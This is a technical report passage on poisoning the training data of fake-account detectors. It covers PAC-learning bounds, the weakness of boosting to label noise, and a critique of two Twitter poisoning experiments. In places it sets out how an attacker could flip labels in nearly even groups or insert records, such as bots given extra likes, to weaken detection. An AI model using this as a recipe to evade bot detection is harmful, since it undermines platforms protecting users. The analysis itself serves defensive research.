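Theorists studied corrupted training data long before anyone worried about fake-account classifiers. They mostly used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule and must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly right. The learner is given a class of rules that contains the true one, but it must succeed for every rule in that class and every distribution of examples.

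Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied learning when each example has a probability η of coming from an adversary, who may supply anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state. However, chance decides which examples the adversary supplies, so the adversary cannot choose to replace the most informative honest ones. This is close to insertion, with η as the inserted examples' share of the final training set.

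Kearns and Li's "Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors" proves that no learner can guarantee false positive and false negative rates both below ε if the rate of malicious training examples, η, is ε/(1 + ε) or more. By the paper's own summary, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% malicious examples. The result needs only a mild condition on the class of rules being learned, and it holds however much data or computing power the learner has.

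The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce the same training data. In a version with accounts, 90% of fakes in world A post obvious scams and 10% pose as football fans. Among genuine users in world A, 10% are birdwatchers and the rest post about everyday life. World B swaps the hobbies, so 10% of fakes pose as birdwatchers and 10% of genuine users are football fans.

The adversary controls one training example in eleven. In world A, football fans are fake and birdwatchers are genuine, and the adversary adds examples of both with the wrong labels. In world B, the true labels are reversed, and the adversary again adds examples with the wrong labels. In both worlds, the records labelled fake are 9/11 scammers, 1/11 football fans and 1/11 birdwatchers, and the records labelled genuine are 9/11 everyday users, with the same shares of football fans and birdwatchers. The learner therefore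 cannot distinguish the two worlds. However it classifies the two hobbies, in at least one world it misses 10% of the fakes or flags 10% of the genuine users.

Kearns and Li also found that learners can tolerate a much larger share of malicious examples when they train on both classes. For example, a detector might learn a rule that flags an account if it has every trait on a list drawn from 101 yes-or-no features. If it trains only on fakes, it cannot guarantee an error rate below 10% unless fewer than 0.1% of its examples are malicious. This is a reason not to train a detector on confirmed fakes alone.

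*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) gives the adversary more power. It sees the whole training sample and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm. It then chooses a share of the examples and replaces them with anything it likes. In this report's threat model, this is a white-box attacker who can edit any record, within a budget of η.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, compares the best possible guarantees in these settings. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with enough data, when some rule in the class is perfectly correct. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same features, while a randomised one may choose its answer by tossing a coin, possibly a weighted one.

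| What the attacker can do | Deterministic | Randomised | At η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a random share η of the examples (malicious errors) | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Flip the labels of chosen records | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Replace chosen records entirely (nasty noise) | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |

The deterministic column matches the benchmark. If an attacker adds 1 record for every 19 honest ones, the attacker's share of the final set, η, is 5%, and η/(1 − η) is 1/19, which is α. The learner that makes the fewest training mistakes achieves all three deterministic guarantees, so no other deterministic learner has a better guarantee.

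An example with identical accounts shows why a coin toss helps. Suppose 4% of all accounts have the same features and are either all fake or all genuine. The attacker flips half of their labels, which is 2% of the training set, so the labels are evenly split in both cases. Any fixed answer will be wrong about all 4% in one of the cases, while a coin toss for each account will be wrong about roughly 2% in either case. Deleting accounts by coin toss would be hard to defend, but a platform could use a probability near one half as a reason for a phone check.

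Blanc shows that without these large groups of identical accounts, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one. Systems with over 1,000 features per account should rarely have such groups. But this requires a different learning algorithm, because a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes can still lose the full 2η even when no accounts are identical, as in the example with thresholds of 10 and 15.

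A supply of trustworthy unlabelled accounts also lowers the error guarantee for randomised learners under nasty noise from 1.5η to η, though Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this. Platforms have many unlabelled accounts, but an operator who creates fakes in bulk alters that supply too.

These theorems assume that the class contains a perfect rule, which is doubtful for fake accounts, since even experienced people cannot classify some of them. The 2η and α limits derived above do not need that assumption. The impossibility results also depend on distributions built to be hard, such as the two worlds of football fans and birdwatchers. They rule out a better guarantee that holds for all data, but on a particular dataset the same number of changes may do far less damage.

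### Relabelling fakes at random

Flipping labels at random usually does much less damage than the theoretical limit, and the damage depends on whether the labels are flipped from fake to real or from real to fake.

Suppose the defender has unlimited data and can learn, for every combination of feature values, the share p of accounts with those values that are fake. The rule with the fewest errors flags an account when p is above 1/2. This rule is the Bayes classifier, which we call the ideal rule.

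Now the attacker picks a share ρ of the fakes at random and relabels them as genuine. Among accounts with the same features, the share labelled fake falls from p to p(1 − ρ). The ideal rule for the poisoned labels flags an account when p(1 − ρ) > 1/2, which means

p > 1/(2(1 − ρ))

This is a special case of a formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) for random flips in both directions at different rates.

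| Share of fakes relabelled (ρ) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule flags accounts when p exceeds | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 1 |

Suppose 100 accounts have the same features as lena_0417, and 60 of them are fake. The ideal rule flags all 100 and makes 40 mistakes, all false positives. After the attacker relabels 20% of the fakes as genuine, 48 of the accounts are labeled "fake" and 52 "genuine". The rule now passes all 100 and makes 60 mistakes, all false negatives. In a group where 90 of 100 accounts are fake, the same attack leaves 72 labeled "fake", so the rule still flags all 100.

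One-sided flipping, as in Kantartopoulos and colleagues' attack, therefore raises the ideal rule's false negatives and lowers its false positives.

At ρ = 20%, random relabelling affects only accounts with p between 0.5 and 0.625. Passing such an account instead of flagging it raises the chance of a mistake from 1 − p to p, an increase of at most 0.25. If 4% of all accounts are in that range, overall error rises by at most 1 point. In a training set that is half fake, the attacker has flipped 10% of all labels, for which the benchmark would allow a rise of 20 points. When fake and genuine accounts are easy to tell apart, random relabelling does little damage until ρ gets close to 50%.

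Once the attacker relabels slightly more than half of the fakes, the rule flags nobody. If 5% of the records are fake, this takes just over 2.5% of all labels. When the two classes are perfectly separable, the error then rises from 0 to 5%, so even random flips reach the 2η limit in this case.

A defender who knows ρ can restore the original rule exactly by lowering the threshold on the poisoned probability from 0.5 to (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.4 when ρ is 20%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the two kinds of training error differently has the same effect, and their methods stayed above 88% accuracy on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. The flips also leave the ranking of accounts unchanged, because p(1 − ρ) rises whenever p does. With unlimited data, a platform that flags a fixed number of the highest-scoring accounts would therefore flag the same ones as before.

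Platforms that are more cautious about flagging real people are more exposed. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) considers defenders who weight the two kinds of error differently. Their ideal rule is still a threshold on p. If wrongly flagging a person is five times as bad as missing a fake, that threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. After an attacker relabels 20% of the fakes as real, at most 80% of the records in any group of accounts can be labelled fake. This is below the threshold, so a platform that does not notice the poisoning will flag nobody, even accounts that are certain to be fake.

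### Random flips in both directions

If the attacker flips fake and genuine labels with the same probability η, the share labelled fake becomes η + (1 − 2η)p. As long as η is below 50%, this share is above 50% exactly when p is, so the ideal rule stays the same. In the group with 60 fakes, flipping 20% of the labels in each class relabels 12 fakes as genuine and 8 genuine accounts as fake. That leaves 56 labelled fake, still a majority. When η is 50%, the labels contain no information about which accounts are fake.

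A learner that picks the model with the fewest training mistakes is also safe from such flips, given enough data. A model with true error R appears to have an error of η + (1 − 2η)R, so the best model still has the lowest apparent error. But the flips shrink the differences between models, so the learner needs more records to tell them apart. With η at 20%, for example, true errors of 10% and 14% appear as 26% and 28.4%.

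*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gave an efficient algorithm for learning one important family of logical rules that works at any rate of random label errors below one half. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same 50% limit for two classes with unlimited data, and notes that performance gets worse as the two classes' flip rates move apart. Malicious examples are far more harmful than random label flips. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy is impossible once 9.1% of examples are malicious, but can still be possible when 40% of labels are randomly flipped.

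Random label flips leave the ideal rule unchanged only if the threshold is one half. *Red Bots Do It Better* used a threshold of 0.3 on Botometer's scores. If those scores were exact probabilities learned from labels with 20% flipped at random, a score of 0.3 would correspond to a true probability of 1/6, and the study would have flagged many more genuine accounts. A platform with a threshold of 0.9 would flag no accounts, because probabilities learned from these labels cannot exceed 0.8.

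### Raising both kinds of error

Relabelling fakes as genuine can only make the ideal rule flag fewer accounts, and relabelling genuine accounts as fake can only make it flag more. An attacker who wants this rule to both miss more fakes and flag more genuine accounts must therefore relabel in both directions, and must do so in different groups of accounts, because opposite changes within one group cancel out.

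Suppose the training set has 100 records that resemble lena_0417, 60 of them fake, and 100 that resemble very active football fans, 40 of them fake. Before the attack, the ideal rule flags the first group and passes the second, which gives 40 false positives and 40 false negatives.

The attacker relabels 11 fakes in the first group as genuine, which leaves 49 labelled fake. In the second group, the attacker relabels 11 genuine accounts as fake, which brings the number labelled fake to 51. The rule now passes the first group and flags the second. Measured against the true labels, it produces 60 false negatives and 60 false positives, up from 40 of each. The 22 changed labels have caused 40 extra mistakes, close to the maximum of 44.

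The attack is this efficient because both groups were nearly evenly mixed. If 95 of the 100 accounts in the first group had been fake, the attacker would have needed 46 flips to change the group's classification. An attacker who knows where the classifier is least certain can therefore do much more with the same number of flips than one who flips labels at random, though a classifier already makes many mistakes where it is uncertain.

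The ideal rule treats each group of accounts separately, but real learners usually do not. A linear model uses the same feature weights for all accounts, so changing labels in one region can tilt its boundary and cause errors in another. Flipping labels in only one direction, such as from fake to real, might therefore raise both the false-positive and false-negative rates, which is one reason experiments should measure them separately.

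### Why real learners can lose more

When a learning algorithm minimises the number of training mistakes, each record adds at most one to the total. Most algorithms replace this count with a smoother penalty that is easier to minimise, and under many such penalties a single record can outweigh hundreds of others.

A linear model fitted by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, is a simple case. Suppose 50 genuine accounts each follow 2 accounts for every follower they have, and 50 fakes each follow 14. With genuine accounts coded as −1 and fakes as +1, the fitted line crosses zero at a ratio of 8. The model flags accounts where the line is above zero, so it classifies all 100 correctly.

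An attacker now inserts one account labeled "genuine" that follows 2,000 others and has 5 followers, a ratio of 400. If the line kept its slope, the squared error at that distant point would be very large, so the line flattens and crosses zero at a ratio of about 19. All 50 fakes now fall below the threshold, so one insertion, with α at 1%, has raised the error on the original records from 0 to 50%. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would have misclassified the new record or, at worst, lost 1 percentage point of accuracy.

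This particular attack is easy to prevent. If the model uses the logarithm of the ratio, the same insertion moves the threshold only from 5.3 to 5.6. A decision tree only checks whether the ratio is above some value, so a ratio of 400 has the same effect as a ratio of 20. A human reviewer would also probably notice that an account with a ratio of 400 was labelled genuine. But the example shows that the α limit does not apply to learners that minimise something other than mistakes.

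Learners can also do badly when the flips are random and symmetric, even though such flips should be harmless in theory. The best-known case is boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. AdaBoost, a widely used version, adds up a penalty of e^(−m) for each record, where the margin m is the size of the vote, positive if the vote is right and negative if wrong. A record that the vote gets wrong by 1 adds 2.7 to the total, and one it gets wrong by 5 adds 148.

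*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that randomly flipping training labels can make a booster no better than guessing. The theorem covers AdaBoost and every other booster whose penalty is convex (bowl-shaped, or at least never curving downwards) and meets a few mild conditions. For any such penalty and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, the paper constructs a dataset of four records that the booster can classify perfectly without noise but gets two of the four wrong with noise.

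All four records are fakes, with two features each. For AdaBoost with 10% of labels flipped, the following values work:

| Record | First feature | Second feature | Score after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin record | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The first feature is positive for every record, so a rule that used only that feature would classify all four correctly. But it would need a large weight on the feature to make confident predictions for the records where its value is small. That weight would produce an extremely confident prediction for the large-margin record, so the occasional copy with a flipped label would add a large loss.

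The booster therefore keeps the first weight small, at about 1.27, and lowers the remaining penalty by putting a weight of about 2.01 on the second feature. The second weight raises the score of the puller, whose second feature is five times as large as a penalizer's and has the opposite sign. The same weight makes both penalizers' scores negative, so the booster classifies them as genuine.

With ten copies of each record, and one copy in each ten mislabelled, the training set has 40 records. The rule based on the first feature makes 4 mistakes on this set, and the rule AdaBoost chooses makes 20. AdaBoost still chooses that rule because its penalty is lower. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would have chosen a correct rule.

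Neither stopping training early nor setting a fixed limit on the size of the weights in advance prevents the failure. Long and Servedio also ran three boosters on 100 larger constructed datasets with yes-or-no features and 10% label noise. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, and still 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which have gentler penalties.

### What the worst cases do not show

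The theorem shows that a bad dataset exists for each penalty and noise rate, but not how common such datasets are, or that a detector trained on ordinary accounts would lose anything like 50 points. The construction needs one record with a very large margin, several with tiny margins, and only two features to fit them all. Real detectors have hundreds or thousands of features, many of which overlap, so a booster may be able to reduce its penalty without fitting one group of records worse to fit another better.

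The damage also depends on the kind of model. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear vote is at fault and that researchers have wrongly blamed convex penalties. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build linear models, decision trees and several other kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails with a linear model but learns the ideal rule with a tree at any noise level below one half. A tree avoids the conflict because it can treat the large-margin record separately and give modest scores to the others.

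The two papers are compatible. Long and Servedio point out that their proof depends on linear hypotheses, and that other boosters, which build branching programs (a relative of decision trees), tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their result does not show how well boosted trees classify accounts unlike those in the training set.

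AdaBoost may also be vulnerable outside constructed examples. Long and Servedio cite several earlier experiments in which it performed poorly on noisy data, and the usual explanation is that it gives too much weight to fitting mislabelled records. This is a much milder problem than accuracy falling to that of a coin toss, and experiments are needed to measure how large it is for fake accounts.

Results on ordinary data are also less reassuring when an attacker chooses some of the records. Accounts with the values in Long and Servedio's table are unlikely to turn up together by chance, but an attacker could try to insert records that create a similar conflict. The attacker would need to know roughly how the detector computes its features, and to control enough of those features to place records where they do the most harm.

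## Two experiments on Twitter data

Two early experiments suggest that even random poisoning can greatly reduce a fake-account classifier's accuracy. Kantartopoulos and colleagues (2020) lowered a classifier's accuracy from 81% to 38% by adding 5% more records. Price (2019) lowered the accuracy of Twitter bot detectors by up to 20 percentage points in *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models*. Price did this work for a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology and found little earlier research on poisoning such detectors.

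These losses are surprisingly large for attacks that picked records at random, since in theory random changes usually do much less harm than chosen ones. Both results are also open to doubt. Several of Kantartopoulos and colleagues' figures contradict one another, and their data may not contain any genuine accounts. In the other experiment, most of the loss may come from how Price measured accuracy.

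### Two attacks on a classifier of tweets

Kantartopoulos and colleagues' dataset contains about three million tweets, one per record. The classifier uses the author's region, language, number of followers, number of accounts followed and a running count of past activity called "updates", as well as whether the tweet is a retweet. It does not use the tweet's text. The researchers trained it on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%.

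The learner was AdaBoost, with the default settings of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. It combined up to 50 trees, each testing a single condition, such as whether the author has more than 1,000 followers. Kantartopoulos and colleagues chose AdaBoost partly because they considered it generally resistant to noise, although Long and Servedio had proved years earlier that random label errors can ruin it on some datasets.

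The relabelling attack looks for a share of poisoned records that is large enough to bring accuracy below 60%:

1. Relabel 1% of the records, picking fakes at random and giving each one a random label from a list of "clean" labels.
2. Train the classifier and measure its accuracy.
3. If accuracy is far above 60%, raise the share by 3 points. If accuracy is only a little above 60% and the share is already over 6%, raise it by 1 point.
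4. Repeat until accuracy falls below 60%.

These steps follow the researchers' prose description. Taken literally, their pseudocode would stop after one pass if accuracy was still above 60%, because it increases a loop counter instead of the share.

The insertion attack has no accuracy target. For each new entry, the attacker copies a random record, gives it another author's name and changes its label to a legitimate account type. The attacker also sets the region to "Unknown", marks the tweet as an original, and takes the update count from another random record. The language and follower numbers stay unchanged.

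Changing the author's name has no effect on training, because the name is not one of the classifier's features. Relabelling also changes nothing for the copied records that were already labelled genuine. The edits to region and tweet type probably matter more. They make the attack less random than it looks, because every inserted record is an original tweet from an unknown region with a genuine label. The classifier may learn to treat that combination as a sign of a genuine account, and if many fakes share it, the classifier will start to miss them.

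Kantartopoulos and colleagues first tried both attacks on the whole dataset. They then divided the data into 12 frames of equal size and trained a new classifier on each, as a platform might if it retrained every two hours on the latest tweets. The last column of the table shows the loss of accuracy divided by the percentage of records changed.

| Attack | Records changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost per 1% changed |
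|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, whole dataset | 7% | 81% | 48% | 4.7 |
| Insertion, whole dataset | 5% | 81% | 38% | 8.6 |
| Relabelling, average of 12 frames | 5% | 83% | 44% | 7.8 |
| Insertion, average of 12 frames | 10% | 83% | 67% | 1.6 |

Insertion did almost twice as much damage per record as relabelling on the whole dataset, whereas relabelling did almost five times as much as insertion across the frames. Kantartopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend insertion to an attacker in the first setting and relabelling in the second, but they do not explain why the order reverses.

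### Results that jump from frame to frame

The averages hide large differences between the frames.

| Frame | Clean accuracy | Share relabelled | Accuracy after relabelling | Share inserted | Accuracy after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1% | 19% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 87% | 1% | 49% | 10% | 63% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 43% | 10% | 72% |
| 4 | 98% | 10% | 36% | 10% | 87% |
| 5 | 37% | 1% | 37% | 5% | 83% |
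| 6 | 84% | 1% | 44% | 12% | 59% |
| 7 | 81% | 9% | 36% | 15% | 40% |
| 8 | 85% | 1% | 54% | 12% | 52% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 51% | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 96% | 10% | 56% | 10% | 73% |
| 11 | 72% | 1% | 56% | 10% | 74% |
| 12 | 98% | 5% | 51% | 5% | 92% |

In frame 1, relabelling 1% of the records lowered accuracy from 78% to 19%. This is far worse than guessing, and reversing the classifier's answers would have given 81% accuracy. In frame 4, the attack relabelled 10% of the records. The stated procedure implies that accuracy was still above 60% when 9% had false labels. Relabelling one more percentage point lowered it to 36%, a fall of at least 24 points. Because the drop was so abrupt, an average loss of accuracy per 1% of records relabelled describes it poorly.

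A sudden drop is possible in principle. For example, the ideal rule for randomly relabelled data flags no accounts once slightly more than half of the fakes have false labels. But the drops could also be chance variation between training runs. Kantartopoulos and colleagues give only one result for each frame and don't report how much it would vary with another random choice of records. Repeating the runs would have taken little time, since training on the whole dataset took about ten minutes on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory.

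The poisoned classifier was more accurate than the clean one in two frames. Insertion raised accuracy from 37% to 83% in frame 5 and from 72% to 74% in frame 11. The large gain in frame 5 also distorts the average. Without that frame, insertion lowers average accuracy from 88% to 66%, a loss of 22 points instead of 16.

The swings most likely occur because the mix of classes changes from frame to frame, which Kantartopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. If 98% of a frame's records belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class will score 98%. Small changes in training might make such a classifier always predict the other class instead, which would drastically change its accuracy. The researchers do not give the share of fakes in each frame, so readers cannot tell whether a clean accuracy of 98% reflects a good classifier or a frame made up mostly of one class.

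A smaller oddity is that the relabelling attack on frame 12 stopped at 5%, although the stated steps go from 1% to 4%, then to 7%, 8% and so on.

### Checking the error rates

The attacker in this threat model wants more false positives and more false negatives, but the insertion attack on the whole dataset increased only the false negatives. The poisoned classifier missed 50% of fakes, up from none, while false positives fell from 16% to 2%. Both changes are to be expected from an attack that adds only records labelled genuine. Kantartopoulos and colleagues describe the relabelling attack on the whole dataset as an attempt to raise false negatives. They leave for future work an attack that could raise false positives by adding genuine users with the features of fakes.

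The poisoned classifier's error rates are also incompatible with its reported accuracy of 38%. A classifier that misses 50% of the fakes and flags 2% of the genuine accounts must have an accuracy between 50% and 98%, whatever the proportion of fakes. The figures still conflict if both percentages are shares of all test records, because the errors would then total 52% and the accuracy would be 48%.

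The clean classifier's figures have a similar problem, because its reported accuracy of 81% does not match its reported counts. It correctly flagged more than 200,000 malicious records, missed none, and wrongly flagged about 40,000 authentic ones. Kantartopoulos and colleagues do not say how many authentic records it passed correctly. Even if it passed none, its accuracy would be about 83% (200,000 of 240,000 records), and any that it did pass would raise that figure. On a test set of 600,000 tweets, a fifth of the data, these counts would mean an accuracy of 93%.

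The counts are rounded, so the gap between 83% and 81% may mean little, but they imply that the classifier labelled almost no authentic records correctly. A program that called every record fake would produce similar figures. It would miss no fakes and score about 83%, and its false positives would be about 17% of all records. The researchers report false positives of 16% in one place and 13% in another. If the clean classifier was calling nearly everything fake, it had learned very little that an attacker could spoil. The published figures are too sparse to show whether this happened.

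### Losses beyond the benchmark

In all four results, accuracy fell by more than the benchmark limits of 2 points per 1% relabelled and 1 point per 1% inserted. Apart from chance, these limits hold for a learner that makes the fewest possible training mistakes. Starting from 81% accuracy, such a learner would keep at least 67% after 7% relabelling and at least 76% after 5% insertion. AdaBoost fell to 48% and 38%, respectively.

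These limits do not apply to AdaBoost, which minimises a different quantity, and its sensitivity to noise could explain some of the excess. But its error here was 52% after 7% of ordinary records were relabelled, worse than its average training error of 33% on data that Long and Servedio designed to make it fail, which had 10% label noise.

The relabelling result looks even stranger given how few of the fakes the attack seems to have relabelled. The researchers mention a false positive rate of 6%, apparently for the poisoned classifier, which got 52% of the test records wrong. Genuine accounts flagged as fake can be at most 6% of the test records, so the fakes it missed must be at least 46%. If the training set had a similar mix, relabelling 7% of its records changed the labels of at most 15% of its fakes.

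Under random relabelling at that rate, an ideal rule would reclassify only groups in which 50% to 59% of accounts are fake. The reported classifier went from missing no fakes to missing at least 46% of them.

One possible explanation is that the attack altered the test data as well as the training data. Kantartopoulos and colleagues say the relabelling attack works on the training set, but the insertion attack copies records from the entire dataset and adds the copies to that dataset before training. They do not say whether they separated the test records before or after this step.

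Contaminated test data would explain only a small part of the lost accuracy. If the researchers separated the test records after the insertion, 4.8% of them would be inserted records with unreliable labels. A classifier unaffected by the poisoning would still classify 81% of the others correctly. Even if it disagreed with every inserted label, its measured accuracy would be 77%, which accounts for 4 of the 43 points lost. The same mistake in the relabelling experiment would account for at most 7 of the 33 points lost.

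### Did the data contain any genuine accounts?

Kantartopoulos and colleagues describe their data as tweets from the 2016 US election and cite a 2018 article on the news site FiveThirtyEight, "Why We're Sharing 3 Million Russian Troll Tweets". The article accompanied a dataset compiled by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University. *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)* (Kim, Graham and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset as nearly three million tweets from 2,848 accounts, all associated with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian "troll factory". *Troll Factories* (Warren and Linvill, 2019) likewise describes the accounts it studies as having a "known IRA affiliation".

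The classifier was almost certainly trained on this dataset. Kantartopoulos and colleagues count about 2,900 users in their data, which is close to 2,848. The columns also match. *Data Story*, a student project on the same release, lists a column called account_type and another that marks retweets, and the insertion attack edits columns with these names.

In the release, though, account_type gives the theme that Linvill and Warren assigned to each troll account, not whether an account is fake or genuine. Their broader categories include right trolls, who imitated Trump supporters; left trolls, who tried to divide Democrats; news feeds, which posed as local news services; hashtag gamers; and fearmongers. None of these categories is for ordinary users.

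Kantartopoulos and colleagues mention no other source of genuine accounts, so they may have treated some of the themes as legitimate. Both attacks choose a replacement at random from a list of "clean" labels or account types, which would be odd if the only labels were fake and genuine. Someone unfamiliar with the coding might, for example, take an account with a news theme to be a real news service.

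If so, the classifier was separating one kind of troll from another, and its "false positives" were trolls as well. Other researchers have deliberately used the release to distinguish kinds of troll. Kim and colleagues used the text of tweets to tell left trolls, right trolls and news feeds apart, and *Russian Troll Account Classification with Twitter and Facebook Data* (2021) tries to reproduce Linvill and Warren's categories. To train a model that recognises trolls among other users, *Still Out There* (2019) had to collect 170,000 ordinary accounts for comparison. Kantartopoulos and colleagues cite that study but do not mention adding a comparison group of their own.

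The lack of genuine accounts in the dataset matters more than the inconsistent percentages. The main finding might still hold despite an arithmetic error, but a dataset without genuine accounts cannot show how easily an attacker could make a classifier confuse fake accounts with genuine ones. Region, language and follower counts might predict a troll's theme better or worse than they predict whether an account is fake, and poisoning would then have a different effect.

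Treating each tweet as a record causes further problems. The data contain about three million tweets from fewer than 3,000 accounts, so each account appears roughly 1,000 times on average, with much the same region, language and follower numbers. Randomly splitting the tweets into training and test sets would put tweets by the same account in both, so the classifier could do well on the test by recognising accounts from the training set. The repetition should also make random relabelling less harmful, because many other tweets by the same account would still have the correct label.

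The unit also affects how many labels the attacker must change. Relabelling 7% of three million tweets one at a time takes 210,000 changes. A platform is more likely to store one label per account, and relabelling 7% of 2,848 accounts takes about 200. If the attacker chose the accounts that tweeted most, even fewer changes would cover 7% of the tweets.

### Adding mislabelled copies of accounts

Price's experiment avoids several of these problems. Its records are accounts, and some are certainly genuine. It uses Cresci-2017, a public collection of labelled Twitter accounts, including 3,474 whose owners the compilers contacted to confirm that they were human. The fakes include 3,351 "fake followers" that the compilers bought from three online markets, spambots that advertised jobs or scam links, and "social bots" that imitated real people while promoting an Italian politician, a phone app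 or products on Amazon.

Price trained three separate detectors for each type of bot: a linear model, a nearest-neighbour model and a support vector machine. The nearest-neighbour model gives an account the most common label among the training accounts most like it. The support vector machine separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The detectors used ten features, such as the numbers of posts, likes and followers. Twitter had already withdrawn two of these, the time zone and its offset, from its public data service in 2018. The table shows the clean accuracy of the nine detectors.

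| Type of bot | Linear model | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bots | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Fake followers | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Spambots | 95% | 98% | 93% |

Price poisoned the data by copying a random share of the records, from 1% to 20%, reversing each copy's label, and adding the copies to the dataset. Price calls this label flipping, but here it counts as insertion because the original records keep their correct labels. When the added copies equal 20% of the original dataset, they make up 16.7% of the enlarged one. Price repeated the process three times with different random samples.

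Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points, and the lowest accuracy was about 75%. The linear models were the most sensitive and the nearest-neighbour models the least. Price, Nõmm and Priisalu (2019) report the same maximum loss in a short paper with the same title.

In theory, this attack should hardly affect a good learner with plenty of data. Adding the copies is equivalent to randomly flipping labels in both directions at a rate of one in six, which doesn't change the ideal rule.

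The loss is also suspiciously close to the worst case. The benchmark limit for inserting 20% more records is 20 points. An attacker could approach that limit only by choosing the records very well, but Price's were random.

### What happens if the copies are in the test

A simpler explanation is that the detectors' measured accuracy fell because predictions that disagreed with the false labels were counted as errors. Price writes that the detectors were fitted to the poisoned data "with a cross-validation of ten". In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. If the flipped copies were already in the data, each test would include some of them. Price does not say whether the reported accuracies come from these tests or from a separate set of clean accounts.

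Suppose the copies were in the test, and suppose the poisoning had done no harm at all. A detector with a true accuracy of a would still be right about that share of the original records. On the flipped copies it would score as correct only where it was really wrong, a share of 1 − a. If the attacker adds a share q of flipped copies, the measured accuracy is therefore

(a + q(1 − a)) / (1 + q)

For the linear detector of social bots, with a clean accuracy of 93%, this gives:

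| Flipped copies added | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy if the detector is unharmed | 93% | 89% | 85% | 82% | 79% |

The detector's accuracy would appear to fall by 14 points even if it had learned nothing wrong. The lowest accuracy Price reports is about 75%, so perhaps 4 points of the loss would reflect real damage.

The same calculation lowers the accuracy of the support vector machine for social bots from 96% to 81%, and that of the nearest-neighbour detector from 98% to 82%. After the attack, the linear detector would therefore be the least accurate of the three and the nearest-neighbour detector the most accurate, simply because they began in that order. But the linear detector would also have lost slightly less accuracy than the others. If it in fact lost the most, as Price's description suggests, poisoning probably did harm it somewhat.

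Cross-validation can also exaggerate the harm. When an original record is in the test set, its flipped copy is in the training data about nine times out of ten, and a nearest-neighbour model will treat that copy as the closest possible match. A model that used only the nearest account would often give the wrong answer, though one that took a vote among the nearest five would usually avoid this error. New accounts on a real platform would not have mislabelled copies in the training set unless an attacker had copied them specifically.

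Price could have set aside some clean accounts before adding the copies, then tested every poisoned detector on those clean accounts. This would have avoided the ambiguity, because any measured loss of accuracy would have been real.

### Giving bots more likes

Price also tried an attack that leaves every label correct. Bots in the Cresci-2017 collection rarely like other people's posts, and all three types of detector rely on this. For example, checking whether an account has fewer than about nine likes per 10,000 posts separates most spambots from genuine accounts. Price again copied random accounts and added them to the data, this time raising the like count of every bot among the copies. Training on bots with hundreds or thousands of likes might stop the detectors from using a low count as evidence that an account is a bot.

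An operator could do this without access to the labels, since a bot can like 150 posts as easily as a person can. The operator would only need some of the altered bots to enter the training set correctly labelled. The scoring problem also affects this attack less, because labelling an altered bot correctly does not lower a good detector's score.

Eight of the nine detectors showed no significant loss of accuracy. The linear model for spambots did, and its accuracy tended to level off at around 80%, down from 95%. Like counts were especially important for detecting spambots. When Price removed that feature, the F1 score fell to 89%, while removing any other single feature left it between 92% and 95%.

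Price tested copies of 1% to 30% of the accounts and 50 different ranges of added likes, which makes 1,500 combinations, and averaged the results over ten poisoned datasets. From these, Price picked out three combinations with unusually low accuracy and tried each of them on two further datasets:

| Accounts copied | Likes added to each bot | Average of ten datasets | First new dataset | Second new dataset |
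|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1,700–1,750 | 82% | 82.6% | 83% |
| 19% | 250–300 | 77% | 88% | 87% |
| 3% | 150–200 | 79.5% | 93% | 94% |

Only the result for 22% recurred. It is probably the most reliable evidence of damage in either study, but it applies to one detector of nine and required many extra records. The result for 3%, about 140 spambots, would have been much more alarming if it had recurred, but on the new datasets the attack lowered the detector's score by only 1 or 2 points.

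Selection probably explains some of the difference, because the lowest of 1,500 noisy averages will usually be below its true value, but it may not explain all of it. If a typical run has an accuracy of about 93.5%, an average of 79.5% over ten runs means a combined shortfall of 140 percentage points. No single run could lose that much, so at least two must have been far below 93.5%. For example, three runs at about 47% and seven at 93.5% would give the same average.

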